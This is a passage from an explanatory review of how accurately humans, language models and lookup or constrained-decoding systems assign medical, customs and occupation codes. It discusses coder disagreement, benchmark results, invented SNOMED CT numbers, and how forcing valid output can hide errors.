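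Hospitals applied these rules very differently. Some reported dehydration for almost none of their pneumonia patients and others for almost half. The auditors found that departments diagnosed common conditions like dehydration differently and disagreed about when they were important enough to report. Before the audit, the ten hospitals reported between 1.1 and 4.0 secondary diagnoses per pneumonia patient. After the auditors applied one standard to all ten, the range narrowed to between 1.6 and 2.8, so more than half of the apparent difference between the hospitals' patients had come from the coding.

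Albagmi and colleagues found errors in secondary diagnoses in only 9.9% of records, far fewer than in the main diagnosis, so secondary diagnoses do not always have the higher error rate. This evidence is weak because the study took consecutive cases from one hospital, but it is a reason not to assume that one hospital's error pattern applies to another.

### When several people code the same record

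Calculating an error rate means assuming that the reviewer is right. Zafirah and colleagues counted the senior coder's answer as correct wherever it differed from the hospital's, provided that experts in the payment system approved it. Agreement studies test that assumption by comparing the answers of people who are all supposed to be competent.

Some researchers measure coding accuracy only on cases where reviewers agree. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a study of several hospitals, the reviewers agreed unanimously on 208 cases (69.3%). The researchers scored only these cases, and 66.8% of them reached the highest of five accuracy levels. This restriction makes the reference coding more trustworthy, but the result does not measure accuracy on the other 30% or so of cases, where the reviewers disagreed.

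Agreement can rise quickly when coders discuss their differences. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, Eastwood, Southern and colleagues (2022) trained six professional coders in Calgary to use ICD-11, with 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice. Two coders then coded the same hospital records. After 40 records, their kappa for the main condition was 0.50. The trainers went over the differences with them and brought in experts, and by the sixtieth record kappa had reached 0.88.

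The comparison used only the broad heading of each code, so two coders counted as agreeing if both chose "heart attack", even if they named different types. Agreement on the full codes could have been lower, but not higher. Kappa measures only agreement, so it could have risen from 0.50 to 0.88 because the coders learned the right answers or because they settled on shared conventions for cases where the rules allowed more than one answer.

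### Error or coding policy?

In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tried to separate coding errors from differences in coding style. They used 110 public notes from outpatient visits that two teams had already coded independently in ICD-10-CM. Two people on Team A had coded each note and resolved their differences, while Team B had used one coder per note. On average, the two teams' codes overlapped by 73% (Jaccard agreement).

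Two clinical coders then judged whether each code from both teams was defensible. They accepted 202 of Team A's 225 codes (89.8%) and 197 of Team B's 228 (86.4%). Removing the rejected codes raised the overlap between the two lists only to 77%, so errors do not fully explain the disagreement.

For one note, the teams had no codes in common, yet the auditor accepted all four of their codes. Both teams coded the patient's constipation, one as "other" (K59.09) and the other as "unspecified" (K59.00). One team also coded that the patient had not been vaccinated against COVID-19, and the other coded quadriplegia. If one list had been the reference and the other a model's output, the model would have scored an F1 of zero.

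The auditors judged only the codes that each team had assigned, so they could not mark a code as missing. Accepting the vaccination code, for example, does not show that the coder was right to leave out quadriplegia. Some of the remaining 23% may therefore be omissions that a stricter auditor would call errors.

Even so, the overlap roughly indicates the score a competent coder would get. For a single note, F1 = 2*J* ÷ (1 + *J*), where *J* is the overlap (Jaccard agreement). If *J* were 0.73 on every note, Team B would score an F1 of 0.84 against Team A. If the teams agreed completely on 73% of the notes and not at all on the rest, the score would be 0.73. A hospital that required an F1 of 0.95 from an AI system on such notes would be asking it to match one team's choices more closely than another human team did.

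Shing and colleagues attribute the systematic part of the disagreement to what they call coding style, or coding policy: a site's or coder's habits about what to code and how much documentation to require. They write the task as

p(code | note, ψ)

which is the probability of a code given the note and the policy ψ. The official guidelines determine which codes are allowed, and the policy determines which of those a coder picks.

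They describe a policy by scores from 1 to 5 on ten scales, six for diagnoses and four for procedures. On the scale for problem scope, 1 means coding only the patient's main complaint, 3 means adding the problems the doctor dealt with that day, and 5 means coding every problem in the record. On the scale for inference, a coder at 1 codes only conditions the doctor names, and a coder at 5 infers them from laboratory results and medication. The model that gave the bowel patient D62 behaved like a coder at 5.

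The researchers estimated a site's policy by having a language model score 150 of the site's coded records and averaging the scores. They then described the resulting policy in the prompt of another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without retraining it, and had it code other records from the same site. For comparison, they also gave it two extreme policies, one with every scale set to 1 and one with every scale set to 5. The table shows F1 for diagnosis codes on a scale of 0 to 100.

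| Records | No policy given | Local policy | All 1s | All 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
| Public notes, scored against Team A | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| Public notes, scored against Team B | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| Hospital discharge summaries (MIMIC-IV) | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

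The local policy raised F1 on all the outpatient records, by up to 26 points, while the all-5s policy lowered it everywhere, by up to 21 points. Neither policy added medical knowledge, so a large part of a model's score depends on whether it codes as broadly or as narrowly as the people who wrote the reference coding.

The 26-point gain came from the notes from several hospitals, whose coders recorded very little. The all-1s policy gained 22 points on those notes, so an instruction to code less could achieve most of the improvement. A carefully written prompt with no local policy also achieved some of the gains, scoring 49.5 across all five sets of records, compared with 41.8 for the simple prompt. Both prompts scored 56.2 when the local policy was added.

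The ten scales also do not explain the disagreement that prompted the study. Teams A and B have nearly identical average policies, differing mainly in that Team A is slightly more willing to infer, yet they disagree on about a quarter of their codes. Shing and colleagues conclude that their scales do not capture some of the habits that distinguish coders. The model probably also makes real mistakes, because even with the local policy it scored 69.6 and 65.9 against the two teams, below the 73 to 84 that one team would score against the other.

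On the inpatient records, from a research collection called MIMIC-IV, using the local policy lowered F1 slightly, from 48.8 to 46.1. The extreme policies still had large effects, and the all-1s policy cut F1 by 38 points, more than any mismatch did on outpatient records. The model was evidently following its instructions, but the description of the local policy was not useful. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales, which they designed for outpatient visits with about two codes each, are too coarse for hospital stays with an average of 14.5 codes. The local coders scored 4.5 out of 5 for problem scope, which left little room on that scale to describe how they code.

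Another possible reason is that the original coders had the full inpatient record, while the model had only the discharge summary. If a code depends on a nursing note or an operation report that the summary omits, no policy can help the model find it. The exception matters for the bowel patient, whose case is much closer to these records than to a short clinic visit.

The local policy affected procedure codes less than diagnosis codes. For procedure codes, it raised F1 by 5.4 points on one set of outpatient records and lowered it by 1.6 on the other. Shing and colleagues suggest this is because the sites differed less in how they coded procedures.

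Most of this evidence concerns ICD-10, but experts also disagree when they annotate clinical text with SNOMED CT, according to Shing and colleagues, who cite a 2018 study by Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues. For example, one coder may choose "pneumonia" and another "bacterial pneumonia", although a program can use SNOMED CT's hierarchy to treat the pair as a partial match.

### What a mismatch means for an audit

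A policy is not acceptable merely because a hospital follows it. Shing and colleagues note that some preferences, such as how specific to be, fall within the guidelines, while others come close to breaking them, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor called only probable. If a clinic's coders habitually do this, a model that copies them will score a higher F1 against their codes and break the rules more often. (Hospitals can also have financial reasons to code broadly, which the section on payment covers.)

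An auditor who compares the model's codes for the bowel patient with the experts' will find that the model added D62 and left out I48.91, the code for atrial fibrillation. Adding D62 is an error under any policy the guidelines allow, because no doctor diagnosed anaemia. Leaving out I48.91 might be an error too, but another competent coder might have done the same if the record mentions atrial fibrillation only in the patient's history and nobody examined or treated it during the stay.

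An auditor who sees only the codes can't tell these cases apart. The auditor also needs the record, the official rules and a written statement of what the hospital wants coded. Having a second expert independently code a sample of the same records also helps. If the two experts disagree about atrial fibrillation as often as the model disagrees with either of them, the hospital needs to settle its policy before it can count the model's errors.

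## How accurate are language models at assigning codes?

In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave several models the standard descriptions of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and asked for the codes. The best model, GPT-4, got 33.9% right. The models had no code list to consult and no patient record to interpret, so the test measured only how much of the list they had memorised.

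Training can largely fix a model's poor memory for codes, but the model can still choose the wrong code for a patient. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions, and exact matches rose from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, only 69.2% were exact matches, even after further training on varied wording. In another 18% of cases, the category was right but the detail was wrong.

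Conversely, a model can seem to understand a question but assign poor codes. In late 2024, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues tested Meditron3-70B, an open medical model, on 200 invented emergency cases (*Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*). Doctors and nurses thought it understood the question well in 76% of its answers, but rated only 2% acceptable for the relevance and completeness of the codes.

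### Looking codes up first

With retrieve and select, a model doesn't need to memorise the list. Some of the researchers behind the GPT-4 test tried this with nine models on 500 emergency visits and published the results in the journal NEJM AI in September 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*, the model first wrote the diagnosis in plain words. A search program then found ten similar diagnosis descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records and added how often each had occurred. The model used these results to choose a description and its code.

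Emergency doctors and two AI systems judged the codes without knowing whether a doctor or a model had assigned them. Models did better with the lookup than without it, and in many cases they did better than the doctors who had treated the patients. Even small open models performed well.

The task was easier than coding a hospital stay, because the researchers tested the models only on the main diagnosis and only for patients who went home from the emergency department. The search also gave the models past records, not just a code list. Those records show which codes people usually choose, so some of the improvement may come from matching local coding policy.

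### Whole hospital stays

The bowel patient needs several codes, and the evidence for them is spread across days of notes. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, publishes a ranking called *MedCode* (2026) that covers cases like hers. It uses 2,755 patient records, each with a discharge summary and the doctors' notes from the stay. Two certified coders independently coded each stay in ICD-10-CM and then resolved their differences. They could use a professional lookup tool but no AI. The models received the same records with a prompt asking for the main and secondary diagnoses.

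On November 19, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63.57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 59.06% and Gemini 4 Argon with 58.80%. The ranking had not been updated again by December 5. With 2,755 stays, chance could move a score by up to about two points either way, so it could account for the 0.26-point gap between second and third place. Several newer models scored well below older ones from the same developer, and chance can't explain those gaps.

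| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.57% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.92% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.13% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52.73% | GPT-6 Astra | 48.49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.07% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.51% |

The test's output limit may explain part of the drop for Opus 5.5. Vals AI lets a model produce at most 30,000 tokens per stay. Opus 5.5 used about 46,000 tokens per stay in total, compared with 19,000 for Opus 5. Many models that answer without long reasoning use about 12,000, presumably mostly to read the record. Opus 5.5 was therefore probably near the limit on many stays and may sometimes have run out before finishing its list of codes. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer than 18,000 tokens per stay and still scored four points below GPT 5.1. A hospital can't assume that switching to a newer model will improve its coding.

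Most of the models' errors were omitted codes. Nearly all models did better on the main diagnosis than on secondary ones, but they rarely confused the two. Vals AI also scored the answers by category, so that any code for depression counted as a match for F32.A, "depression, unspecified". Even then the best models did poorly, so they had usually missed the diagnosis altogether.

Models omitted some kinds of codes more often than others. They generally did well on type 2 diabetes (E11.9) and high blood pressure (I10), both of which the bowel patient has. They did much worse on mental disorders and on the Z codes, which record circumstances that affect health, such as not being vaccinated. Some of these omissions may reflect coding policy.

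MedCode measures how closely each model matches one agreed list of codes per stay. We don't know how many of the mismatches are errors, because no other expert judged whether the models' different choices were defensible. Vals AI also doesn't report how often the two coders agreed before they merged their lists. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a third certified coder would score 95% or 75%, so we don't know how far 63.57% is from human performance.

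Vals AI also doesn't explain how it counts extra codes that have no counterpart in the reference coding. It sorts results into correct, mismatched and missing codes. If the reference list for the bowel patient had four codes and a model returned all four plus D62, the breakdown might show no error.

### SNOMED CT numbers from memory

SNOMED CT's numbers don't indicate meaning, so a model without a lookup has to have memorised each one. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models invent these numbers. The task was to find each medical phrase in a discharge summary and give the number of the matching concept. The researchers used 272 summaries from the MIMIC-IV collection and set aside 68 of them for testing. Most of the researchers work at emtelligent, which sells software for the same task.

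The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in four set-ups. In the first, the researchers marked the phrases and the model only had to supply the codes. In the second, the model also had to find the phrases and give the exact character positions of each one's start and end. In the third, it could instead quote each phrase and state which occurrence it meant. In all three, the model had to recall the codes from memory. In the fourth, called "retrieve and select", the model quoted the phrases, a search program found five candidate concepts for each, and the model chose among them.

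| Set-up | Nonexistent, as a share of all numbers | Nonexistent, as a share of distinct numbers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% | Not reported |
| Model finds phrases and gives positions | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% | 1.8–16.3% |
| Model finds and quotes phrases | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% | 44.1–61.2% |
| Retrieve and select | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 18.7–22.6% |

Each range covers the three models. The F1 scores in the second row are very low partly because the models had to give each concept's position in the text, and language models are bad at counting characters. A model could name the right concept and still get no credit because its position was a few characters off.

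The two columns of nonexistent numbers differ because models tend to repeat real numbers and vary the invented ones. Suppose a model outputs ten real numbers nine times each and ten invented numbers once each. Of the 100 numbers in the output, 10% don't exist, but of the 20 distinct numbers, 50% don't exist. Across the three set-ups that relied on memory, nonexistent numbers made up 10.9% to 19.3% of all numbers and 19.5% to 55.0% of distinct numbers.

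A hospital can use the rate for all codes to work out how many entries a lookup would reject. The rate for distinct codes matters more to someone cleaning up old data, because it shows that blocking a few familiar bad codes won't be enough. Each model invented a few codes often and a great many only once or twice. Rarity doesn't identify the invented codes, because most real concepts are also rare in the output.

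All three models invented more numbers when they were given the phrases than when they picked and quoted the phrases themselves. Born and colleagues had expected the opposite. This may be because the prompt required a number for every phrase, so a model could not skip those it was unable to code correctly. Many of the phrases the models did worst on were abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. How common a concept was in other hospital records made almost no difference.

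### What the bad numbers looked like

A format check would catch nearly all the invented numbers, even without a copy of SNOMED CT. In the paper's tables, 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent numbers broke a formatting rule, depending on the model and set-up, and the broken rule was nearly always the check digit. (The paper's conclusion puts the share at about a third, which doesn't match the tables.) The rate in the tables is higher than the roughly 90% expected of random digits. The reason might be that many of the invented numbers were real ones with one digit wrong, since those always fail the check.

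Retired concepts, which have correct check digits, made up 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct numbers that the models produced from memory. They are counted separately from the nonexistent numbers because the editors keep retired concepts in the release and mark them as inactive. Retrieval cut the share to about 0.6%, and some may have remained because the search still covered some retired names. Amazon's commercial tool, Comprehend Medical, produced no nonexistent numbers, but 3.5% of its distinct numbers were retired, which can happen when software takes its codes from an old version of an official list.

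GPT-5.2 sometimes answered in the wrong vocabulary. Asked for a SNOMED CT code for MCV, it gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code for that test. For the same abbreviation, it also gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. A program that allowed codes from either vocabulary would accept both.

Extensions to SNOMED CT cause a less obvious problem. These are concepts that countries and large health systems add for themselves, with properly formed numbers. When working from memory, the models mixed in numbers from two to ten extensions, depending on the set-up, including those of Britain's National Health Service and the American company Kaiser Permanente. The concepts are real and may describe the patient correctly, but a hospital that doesn't use an extension may have no entry for its numbers, and two hospitals could record the same finding under different numbers.

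### What retrieval cost

Retrieve and select almost eliminated nonexistent numbers. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each, which was possible because their output wasn't restricted to the five candidates. But F1 was 19% to 23%, compared with 44% to 61% when the same models quoted phrases and gave the numbers from memory.

Some of that loss probably comes from the search, which may often have left the right concept out of the five candidates. In a similar experiment with job titles, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues found the right occupation among the first five results in 65.1% of cases and among the first thirty in 87.8% (*Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). Their vocabulary has about 390 detailed codes. SNOMED CT has far more, so five candidates are likely to miss the right concept more often.

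The search was also simple. It compared each phrase, without the surrounding sentence, with the concepts' formal names and ignored their synonyms. An abbreviation such as MCV may look little like the formal name. Born and colleagues kept the list short so that the model would focus on the most relevant candidates, and they did not try to find the best settings. Their experiment measures how much accuracy is lost with one basic search program, and a better one could lose much less.

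Retrieval scored higher than recall on a different measure. Born and colleagues calculated how far the text that a model assigned to each concept overlapped with the correct text, then averaged the result over concepts. Retrieval scored between 11.7% and 14.6%, while quoting phrases and recalling numbers scored between 4.8% and 9.0%. This average gives rare concepts more weight, so retrieval may have helped with those while missing many common ones. When the researchers gave partial credit for closely related concepts, retrieval scored 41% to 45% and recall 17% to 27%, so many of the wrong choices must have been near misses.

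The reference labels are also a problem. The researchers found the original labels inconsistent, so they relabelled the summaries with emtelligent's own product, used a small Claude model to remove labels it classified as wrong, and merged the rest with the originals. They acknowledge that this favours their product, which scored an F1 of 89.9%. A language model would lose points for choosing a different but defensible concept. This makes all the F1 scores less trustworthy, though it doesn't obviously explain the gap between retrieval and recall. The counts of nonexistent numbers don't depend on the labels.

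KIRI, an open dictionary-based program that won an earlier competition on these summaries, scored 77.6% after training on the revised labels and produced no nonexistent numbers, so choosing from a fixed list doesn't have to mean low accuracy. The three language models are no longer the newest, and they score between 41% and 50% on MedCode, well below the leader. Current models may therefore do better on SNOMED CT too.

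### Customs, occupations and software flaws

In customs classification, accuracy falls as codes become more exact. Under the Harmonized System, the first two digits of a code give a broad chapter, the first six are the same worldwide, and countries add their own digits after that. For *HSCodeComp*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) collected 632 products from an online marketplace and had experts assign them American ten-digit codes. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search the web and see product photographs, got 82% of the codes right at two digits, 62% at six and 47% at ten. Experienced human experts reached 95% at ten digits.

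Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, used the same products to test a system that works through the tariff in fixed steps. It looks up candidate headings, narrows them down, loads the official notes on the remaining ones and then chooses. It matched 64.2% of the reference codes at six digits. In 35 of the 158 errors at four digits (22%), the search never found the right heading. In another 102 (65%), the right heading was on the model's final shortlist but the model chose a different one, so a longer candidate list would not have helped.

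Zhang and colleagues then examined all 226 products for which the system's six-digit code differed from the reference code. Another language model assessed each one against the official rules, and a person trained in customs classification confirmed or overruled that assessment.

| Verdict | Products |
|---|---|
| The rules favour the system's code | 96 |
| The rules favour the reference code | 34 |
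| Experts could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The product description or reference code is faulty | 13 |

For example, the reference code for a pair of Nike running shoes was a catch-all for footwear, although the tariff has a code that names sports shoes. The system chose the sports shoe code, and the benchmark counted it as wrong. The system also made real mistakes, such as coding a plastic filament for 3D printers by its material when the rules require coding by its form.

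If the 96 verdicts in the system's favour are right, about 15% of the reference codes are wrong and the system's accuracy is about 79%. But in Yang and colleagues' own check, another senior expert re-coded a tenth of the products and disagreed with only 2% of the codes. Neither check establishes the true error rate. An expert who follows the same conventions as the original coders will tend to repeat their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, who call their results preliminary, were judging their own system, and their expert worked from a language model's verdict. They also reviewed only the mismatches, so they could not find products for which the system and the reference gave the same wrong code.

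Langezaal and colleagues used retrieve and select to assign occupation codes to 36,062 job descriptions from a study of lymphoma in East Asia. The system matched 42.6% of the reference codes at the most detailed level. When different coding centres coded the same jobs in that study, they agreed on only 51% to 56%, so the system was much closer to human performance than it appears from its score alone. These descriptions, many of them only two to four words long, are usually harder to agree on than even the main diagnosis on a hospital bill.

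Some of the system's errors came from choosing a narrower code than the human coders did. When they had used the general code for market gardeners and crop growers, the system matched them only 3.9% of the time, and nearly half the time it chose the code for growers of field crops and vegetables. Other errors came from missing information. The code for a company director depends on the company's size, which the descriptions rarely mention. The researchers suspect that the human coders looked up the employers.

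How much these errors matter depends on what people use the codes for. The researchers used the occupation codes to estimate workers' exposure to hazards such as dust and fumes, and these estimates were right 90% to 99% of the time. Most jobs involve no exposure to a given hazard, so a wrong code often leads to the same estimate as the correct one. Among exposed workers, accuracy fell to between 73% and 98%, depending on the hazard.

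The highest score outside medicine comes from software security. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) describes a system that gathers evidence about a software flaw before choosing its code from the Common Weakness Enumeration. It chose the exact code for 85 of 100 flaws, or 92 when the researchers allowed for ambiguous cases. Because the test covered only 100 flaws, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be from about 77% to 91%.

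### Which failures a lookup catches

| Failure | Example | Does a lookup catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | A SNOMED CT number with a wrong check digit | Yes |
| Retired code | I42.0 for a patient discharged in November 2026 | Yes, in the right edition |
| Heading used as a code | D64 on a bill | Yes, if the list marks headings |
| Code from another vocabulary | 787-2 in a SNOMED CT field | Yes |
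| Code from another organisation's extension | A British number in an American record | Only if the hospital's list excludes that extension |
| Valid but wrong code | D62 for the bowel patient | No |
| Too much detail | "Field crop and vegetable growers" for an unspecified crop grower | No |
| Omitted code | I48.91 for the bowel patient | No |

In Born and colleagues' first set-up, in which they supplied the phrases, 13.6% of the numbers that Claude Opus 4.6 gave did not exist, 45.3% were correct, and 41.1% were real but did not match the reference. Looking up whether each number exists would therefore have caught about 25% of the errors (13.6 of 54.7 percentage points). The same calculation gives 20% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These shares would be slightly higher if the lookup also rejected retired numbers, or if the reference coding accepted more than one defensible answer.

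Soroush and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-4's errors in 2024. Of its wrong ICD-10-CM codes, 18.5% did not exist, 12.7% were headings too broad for billing, and the other 68.8% were real codes that a hospital could have put on a bill.

These shares don't count omissions, because the models had to give an answer for every phrase or description. When Born and colleagues' models had to find and quote the phrases themselves, they correctly coded only 32% to 55% of the phrases in the reference. Most errors on MedCode are also missing codes.

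## Does forcing valid codes remove errors or hide them?

A lookup finds invalid codes after a model has written them, whereas constrained decoding stops the model from writing them. But an invalid code shows the hospital that something went wrong with that record. If constrained decoding makes the model write a valid code instead, that code may be right, or it may be wrong in a way no lookup can detect.

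### How the mask works

A constrained decoder blocks a token by setting its probability to zero, a step called masking. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the decoder renormalises them, which means dividing each one by their sum. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, slightly simplified, the new probability of a token *t* is:

P′(*t*) = P(*t*) ÷ Z if *t* is permitted, and 0 if it is not

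P(*t*) is the model's original probability for the token, and Z is the total original probability of all the permitted tokens.

Suppose a model has written "D62" and gives a probability of 0.70 to ending the code there and 0.30 to adding a decimal point. D62 has no subdivisions, so the decoder blocks the decimal point. Z, the total probability of the allowed options, is 0.70, so the new probability of ending the code is 0.70 ÷ 0.70, or 1. The model now appears completely sure of this step, although it was 70% sure before the mask.

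### What happens to the invalid answers

Suppose a model has to code one diagnosis in each of 1,000 similar records. For each record, it assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right code, 0.25 to a valid but wrong code and 0.45 to strings that are not codes. Without a constraint, about 300 of its answers will be right, 250 will be valid but wrong and 450 will be invalid. The hospital's software can handle the invalid answers in several ways.

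| What the software does | Right | Valid but wrong | Flagged for a person | Missing without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks invalid strings and renormalises | 545 | 455 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the model again until the code is valid | 545 | 455 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes invalid answers | 300 | 250 | 0 | 450 |
| Sends invalid answers to a coder | 300 | 250 | 450 | 0 |

Renormalising divides 0.30 and 0.25 by 0.55, so 55% of answers are right and 45% are wrong. Accuracy rises by almost 25 percentage points, but errors that no lookup can find rise by 20 points. Of the 450 answers that a lookup would have caught, about 245 are now right and 205 are wrong in ways a lookup can't catch.

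Retrying until a valid answer appears, which statisticians call rejection sampling, gives the same result as using a mask, because the software discards the invalid answers. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes constrained decoding as an "ad-hoc modification" of rejection sampling. A hospital that automatically regenerates invalid codes therefore hides as many errors as one that uses a mask, unless it logs the failed attempts.

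Sending the invalid answers to a coder leaves fewer silent errors, but the coder has to code 450 records. It also gives better overall accuracy if the coder gets more than 54.5% of those records right. If the coder gets 90% of them right, the hospital would end up with 705 right codes and 295 wrong ones.

The example assumes that all the records are equally difficult, which favors the mask. But a model may be more likely to write an invalid code when it doesn't know the answer. The valid codes that replace the invalid ones would then be right less often than the model's other codes.

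A mask can also hide a second warning sign, a low probability. Some hospitals might send a code to a person whenever the model's probability for it is below, say, 0.50. The mask raises the probability of the right code in the example from 0.30 to 0.55, so that code would pass without review, and a wrong code could pass in the same way. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) measured this effect in a system that recommends web services and found that constrained decoding consistently lowered entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different options.

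A developer can keep the warning by recording how much probability the mask removed, which is 0.45 here. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) uses this quantity to study models that should sometimes decline to act. A constraint can override a correct decision to decline or fix a wrong one. A high value does not always indicate doubt about the diagnosis, because a model that would otherwise write "The code is D62" instead of "D62" also loses a lot of probability to the mask.

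### Masking one token at a time

The table treats each answer as a single choice, but a real decoder masks one token at a time, which can produce quite different results. Suppose a patient with dilated cardiomyopathy goes home in November 2026, after I42.0 has become a heading. A model trained on older records gives a probability of 0.60 to starting with "I42.0" and 0.40 to I42.9 (unspecified cardiomyopathy). If it writes "I42.0", it gives 0.90 to stopping there and 0.10 to adding the character that the new edition requires.

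| Answer | Original probability | Renormalised over whole answers | Masked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| I42.0 (now invalid) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| A subdivision of I42.0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| I42.9 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The decoder allows "I42.0" at the first step because it can still lead to a valid code. At the second step, the decoder blocks the model from stopping, so the model has to add a character. As a result, the model chooses a subdivision 60% of the time, although it originally gave the subdivisions a combined probability of only 6%.

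*AdapTrack* gives the general formula. For two permitted answers *a* and *b*, let Z(*a*) be the product of the Z values at every step of writing *a*, and Z(*b*) the same for *b*. Then:

P′(*a*) ÷ P′(*b*) = [P(*a*) ÷ P(*b*)] × [Z(*b*) ÷ Z(*a*)]

In the example, the original ratio of a subdivision to I42.9 is 0.06 ÷ 0.40, or 0.15. The mask removes nothing on the path to I42.9, so the product for I42.9 is 1, while the product for the subdivisions is 0.10. The new ratio is 0.15 × (1 ÷ 0.10), or 1.5, which matches 0.60 ÷ 0.40.

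This distortion is not always harmful. The heading was right, so masking token by token keeps the model closer to the diagnosis than renormalising over whole answers would. But the model may have no information about the new subdivisions, and then the last character is a guess. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar risk in programming, where constraints can lead a model to write valid programs unlike those in its training data.

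### A proof that a constraint cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, masking never makes a model less accurate. They hold the prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning fixed, so only the final answer can change. Let *Y* be the correct answer, written in *T* tokens. Without a constraint, the chance of a correct answer is P(*Y*). With a constraint, the decoder divides by Z at each step, so the chance becomes:

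P′(*Y*) = P(*Y*) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it is greater than 0 and at most 1, and dividing by it cannot make P(*Y*) smaller. If the mask blocks a token that the model might have written at any step of the correct answer, the Z for that step is below 1 and accuracy rises.

The same reasoning applies to a model that always picks the most probable token. If that token was correct before the mask, the mask allows it and it is still the most probable afterwards.

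The proof also implies that the decoder cannot lower the chance of a valid but wrong code, because it divides the probability of every permitted wrong answer by numbers no greater than 1. Nguyen and colleagues measure accuracy, which counts an invalid code and a valid but wrong one as equally bad. The difference matters for auditing, because a hospital can catch an invalid code with a lookup but cannot catch a valid but wrong one that way.

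The proof also covers only a single answer that is either right or wrong. A hospital stay needs a list of codes, and each code a language model writes depends on the ones before it. If the mask changes the second code, the rest of the list may change too, and the proof doesn't establish whether precision or recall will improve.

The most important condition is that the correct answer must be one the constraint permits. If it isn't, the constrained model has no chance of being right. This could happen to a patient discharged on September 30 if the software has already loaded the October list, because the mask would then block I42.0, the correct code. It also happens in retrieve and select when the search misses the right concept, which probably explains part of the low scores on SNOMED CT. And if the software requires a code for the bowel patient's low haemoglobin, it rules out the correct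 answer, which is no code at all. (The next section deals with cases for which the vocabulary has no suitable code.)

Nguyen and colleagues tested what a model does when the mask blocks its most probable answer. They asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" but blocked both words, allowing only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 82–95% to 76–86%. The models usually chose a word with the right meaning, which the researchers consider promising for filtering prohibited content. In a list of diagnosis codes, however, the nearest permitted alternative is usually a different diagnosis, and the output would not show that the model had ranked another code higher.

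### Where the gains come from

In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues gave ten open models several tasks, including joining the last letters of four names. In one version, the models reasoned freely, then answered in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. The researchers first enforced only the format, then also required the answer to have exactly four letters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

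| Model | No constraint | Format enforced | Format and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Enforcing the format made almost no difference to these models because they already followed it, but requiring four-letter answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then answered "oya". The four-letter requirement made it add another letter, and it added the right one because that letter was already in its reasoning.

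Constrained decoding is most useful in medical coding when the model has identified the right diagnosis but is about to write a malformed code. If it has correctly identified acute blood-loss anaemia, for example, restricting its output to valid codes gives it a good chance of writing D62. If it has misread the record, the restriction only helps it write a valid code for the wrong diagnosis.

On the harder version of the task, with eight names, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 15.5% to 28.7%, so it was still wrong more than 70% of the time. Nearly all those wrong answers presumably had the required eight letters, so checking their length would not catch them.

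### When validity rises and accuracy falls

Other researchers have found that constraints can make models much less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 1,000 questions, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and tracking who was holding an object. Ray compared a prompt that asked for JSON with a decoder that enforced a JSON object containing only the answer.

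Valid output rose from 61.5% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

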